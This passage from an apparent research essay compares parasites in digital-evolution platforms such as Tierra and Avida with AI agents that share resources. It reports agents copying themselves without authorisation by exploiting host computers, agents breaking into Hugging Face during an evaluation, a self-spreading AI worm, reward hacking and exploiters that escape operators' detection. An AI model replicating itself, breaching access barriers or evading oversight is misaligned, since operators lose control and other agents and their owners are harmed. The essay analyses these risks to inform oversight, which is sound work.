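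A skill is a closer match for borrowed code. It is a file of instructions that one agent or person writes and another agent loads into its context. The borrower uses its own computing resources to follow the instructions, and the author loses nothing. Most authors publish skills for others to use, though, so calling the borrowers parasites would be odd.

Computing time is also worth less to an agent than to a digital organism, which uses it to reproduce. An agent that loses computing time finishes its work late or not at all, and whoever is paying for the agent bears the loss. An agent that takes computing time from another gets more done, but it doesn't multiply unless somebody copies it.

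### Who enforces the rules

Organisms in Tierra and Avida run on virtual machines, and their languages have no instructions for reaching the real computer. Many AI agents can run commands on real computers, where the access rules are software that an agent might attack. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite work in which language models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. An agent may therefore be able to get around the kind of rule that is absolute in Avida, so Miller and Drexler's comparison of such rules to the speed of light fits Avida much better than it fits a rented server.

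Operators can change permissions while agents are running. If one agent starts emptying a shared store, its operator can revoke its access without waiting for the other agents to evolve a defence. How much this helps depends on how quickly the operator can respond. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) points out that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to oversee them in real time and will need guardrails in place beforehand.

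The same paper expresses doubt that a useful "sandbox economy", a set of linked markets where agents trade with one another, could be completely sealed off from the human economy. It calls the degree of influence between the two economies the sandbox's permeability. Basic Avida could keep memories closed because its organisms did not need anything from one another. Agents that work together have to exchange something, although two agents with unrelated tasks rarely need access to each other's files.

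### Access is not enough

The first premise is true, but the argument requires a stronger one: that exploiters usually arise when programs have access to one another. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* comes close to claiming this. It describes parasites, hyper-parasites and cooperation in Tierra, says other simulations confirm how productive such systems are, and suggests that digital and natural ecologies converge on the same limited set of interactions.

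Parasites have not evolved on every platform covered so far. Taylor found none in Cosmos, even when programs ran their neighbours' code before their own, and no clear parasite has appeared in the joined-tape soups, where programs can read, run and overwrite their partners. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains that Avida's free-living organisms cannot evolve into parasites, so Avida cannot count as a case of convergence. Only Tierra's parasites arose by themselves, though The Brighter Side of News mentions Avida's host-parasite experiments right after them, as if both showed the same thing.

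Tierra's first parasite also needed an exploit that a single mutation could reach and a rule that rewarded short programs. So the comparison with AI agents depends on whether the agents can find exploits and are rewarded for using them, as well as on what they can access.

### Planning an exploit

AI agents are probably much better than mutation at finding exploits. Miller and Drexler call biological variation short-sighted because each small change has to survive before the next can build on it. Inventors in a market can make several coordinated changes at once, and investors can support a design that does badly at first.

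Miller and Drexler's example of exploitation by design is a pair of repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran. People wrote the programs, each game averaged 200 moves, and a program could affect its opponent only by cooperating or defecting. Even so, many programs in both tournaments were "con men", meaning that they would defect first. This happened in the second tournament even though its entrants had seen the results of the first. TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates on its first move and then repeats its opponent's previous move, won both tournaments.

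Axelrod also simulated a population in which programs with higher scores became more common. Con men multiplied while there were plenty of "suckers", programs that never retaliated. Once suckers became scarce, TIT FOR TAT drove the con men extinct. With enough TIT FOR TAT players to suppress the con men, suckers could survive indefinitely. None of these programs could access another's code, memory or processor, so Miller and Drexler's encapsulation would prevent theft but not this sort of cheating.

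Planning weakens any barrier that works by making exploits improbable. Taylor thought that Cosmos had no parasites partly because no single mutation could turn the platform's ancestor program into one. An agent that could read the platform's manual might make all the necessary changes at once. Planning does not help against a rule like Avida's, unless the agent can also attack the machine that enforces it.

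The agents whose unauthorised message board METR described in August 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay *What Does AI Want?* called this functional self-preservation and replication. Calling it self-preservation is debatable, and calling it replication seems wrong, since the attack did not depend on variants competing over generations. The attack does suggest that capable agents can get past an access barrier during a single task, without a lineage in which to evolve the method.

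Planning also makes cooperation easier to achieve. Ray had to build his mutualists by hand, but the agents in Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment found and used each other's results within one short task.

### What selection acts on

The best-known evolutionary argument about AI is in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that competition between developers may make selection a dominant force in AI. He accepts that the argument depends on competition, which global coordination could in principle prevent.

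*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI systems. Individuals must differ, they must pass on their characteristics, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems meet these conditions, but so do many other technologies. We cannot tell from these conditions alone what is being copied or whether exploiting a neighbour helps it to spread.

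Authors disagree about what counts as an individual organism in the comparison. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a whole trained model as the organism. The model develops through training and reproduces when developers fine-tune it, train a smaller model to imitate it, or build its successor. On this view, ten agents running the same model are not rivals in the evolutionary sense. If one takes another's computing time, the model's lineage gains nothing unless this makes developers or users more likely to keep that model.

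AI agents might well come under selection. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists the replacement of agents according to their performance after release as a selection pressure, though only as one that could become more relevant in future. Behaviour that spreads by imitation could also be under selection, even if the agents themselves are not.

The word "evolution" can mislead in this comparison because it does not always imply a population. *Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* (2026) uses it for continual learning after release, which needs only one system. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) requires that an agent's changes to itself persist across sessions. Such an agent could discover an exploit and keep it, but other agents would not inherit it unless they shared its memory or somebody copied its files.

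### Breeders and ecosystems

Boudry and Friederich object that people decide which AI systems get copied. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry compares this to domesticating animals and argues that AI will not evolve selfishness unless people let it "go feral" and reproduce without supervision. Müller and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from the environment, as in Tierra.

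Müller and colleagues thought that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, was getting closer to being an ecosystem. Boudry replied that the agents' success depends mostly on their scores on two coding benchmarks that people chose. He seems right about this system. In Tierra, by contrast, a parasite succeeded by leaving offspring, without being scored on a task.

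Exploiters can still arise when humans control copying, because operators can select only on what they measure. Suppose operators copy agents' prompts in proportion to the work each agent appears to complete per dollar. At first, one prompt in a hundred leads its agent to take finished work from other agents, so that it appears to complete 1.5 times as much as an honest agent. The ratio of exploiters to honest agents then grows by half in each round, and exploiters are in the majority after 12 rounds, even though the operators did not want them and no agent copied itself.

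If the operators catch and remove 40 per cent of the exploiters in each round, the ratio is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 instead, and the exploiters gradually disappear. But a variant that escaped detection would still have the full advantage of 1.5. Müller and colleagues draw this warning from antibiotic resistance. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, states that imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for whatever escapes it. Boudry accepts this for feral AI, and on these figures it applies to domesticated AI as well. The calculation leaves out the fact that exploiters have less to take as honest agents become scarce, which limits them.

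Boudry also objects that a released model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its spread does not depend on deception. He quotes Eric Drexler, who co-wrote *Comparative Ecology*, as saying that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive. This is a good reason not to assume that a model wants to exploit its neighbours, but a weaker reason to expect that it won't. If taking another agent's answer raises a model's score in training, training will favour parameters that make it do so. Boudry would probably classify this as reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, and he could fairly object to calling it selfish, but the other agent still loses its answer.

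Much therefore depends on whether breeders can spot exploitation. Müller and colleagues say that people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. Boudry answers that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. But a dog breeder can see most of what matters in the dog, whereas testing an agent alone can miss exploitation because the agent has nobody to exploit. Tierra's hyper-parasite would also have seemed harmless if run by itself.

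Müller and colleagues also think domestication is the wrong comparison because farmers bred for traits such as milk yield, which do not help an animal escape, while developers select for intelligence, which might help an AI do so. Boudry counters that chess computers have become far stronger players than any person without becoming harder to control. But chess programs can only choose moves. Their history suggests that ability is harmless when access is narrow, and it is weak evidence about an agent that can browse the web and spend money.

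### What needs replication

Most AI agents still do not reproduce. Those in *TerraLingua* do, but only because its designers gave them a way to. Müller and colleagues originally wrote that no known agent was capable of full self-replication, according to The Brighter Side of News. In their reply to Boudry three months later, they cite systems that have copied themselves without explicit prompting, but add that this was not a result of evolution. Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, reports on a research prototype that learns as it spreads. These are exceptions, but they mean that the lack of replication in most agents reflects how people currently use them and is no longer a clear limit on what agents can do.

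Several lessons from digital evolution do not depend on replication and can apply the first time two agents interact. A program cannot use resources it cannot access. One that runs or obeys another's code makes itself vulnerable to that code, and two agents with write access to the same file can accidentally destroy each other's work.

An exploiter can go from rare to common only if it replicates or people regularly copy it. The cycles of hosts and parasites in Tierra, arms races in which each side inherits its improvements, and the increases in diversity and complexity that parasites caused in Avida also require such copying. Boudry's main reassurance depends on it too. He argues that feral AI would be unlikely to destroy its hosts because parasites rarely do. That may be true of the parasites we see in nature, whose hosts have survived so far, but it is not a general rule of replicators.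 Most of Hickinbotham and colleagues' populations went extinct, even on a grid where some replicators could escape their parasites.

The best candidate for a replicator among today's agents may be the text they pass around. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking a system for five properties: creation of new instances, lasting storage of prompts or memories, ways for these to vary, selection among them, and access to an environment. They want regulators to ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" Papadopoulos and colleagues' self-spreading messages nearly have all five. Agents copied them, saved them in files and reworded them, and some versions spread better than others. The agents were the hosts and supplied the processor time. However, people had written or bred the original messages, and attempts to get such messages spreading on Moltbook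 mostly failed.

If text is what replicates, it matters whether the replicator carries its own defence. Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson's argument that parasites are inevitable applies to defences that replicators carry. These defences slow replication, and a mutation can remove them. A warning in an agent's prompt is such a defence. It takes up space, and an agent that edits its own instructions, or an operator who shortens them to save money, may delete it during a long period without attacks. A permission that the operator sets outside the agent is more like Avida's memory rule, because the agent does not carry it and copying errors cannot remove it.
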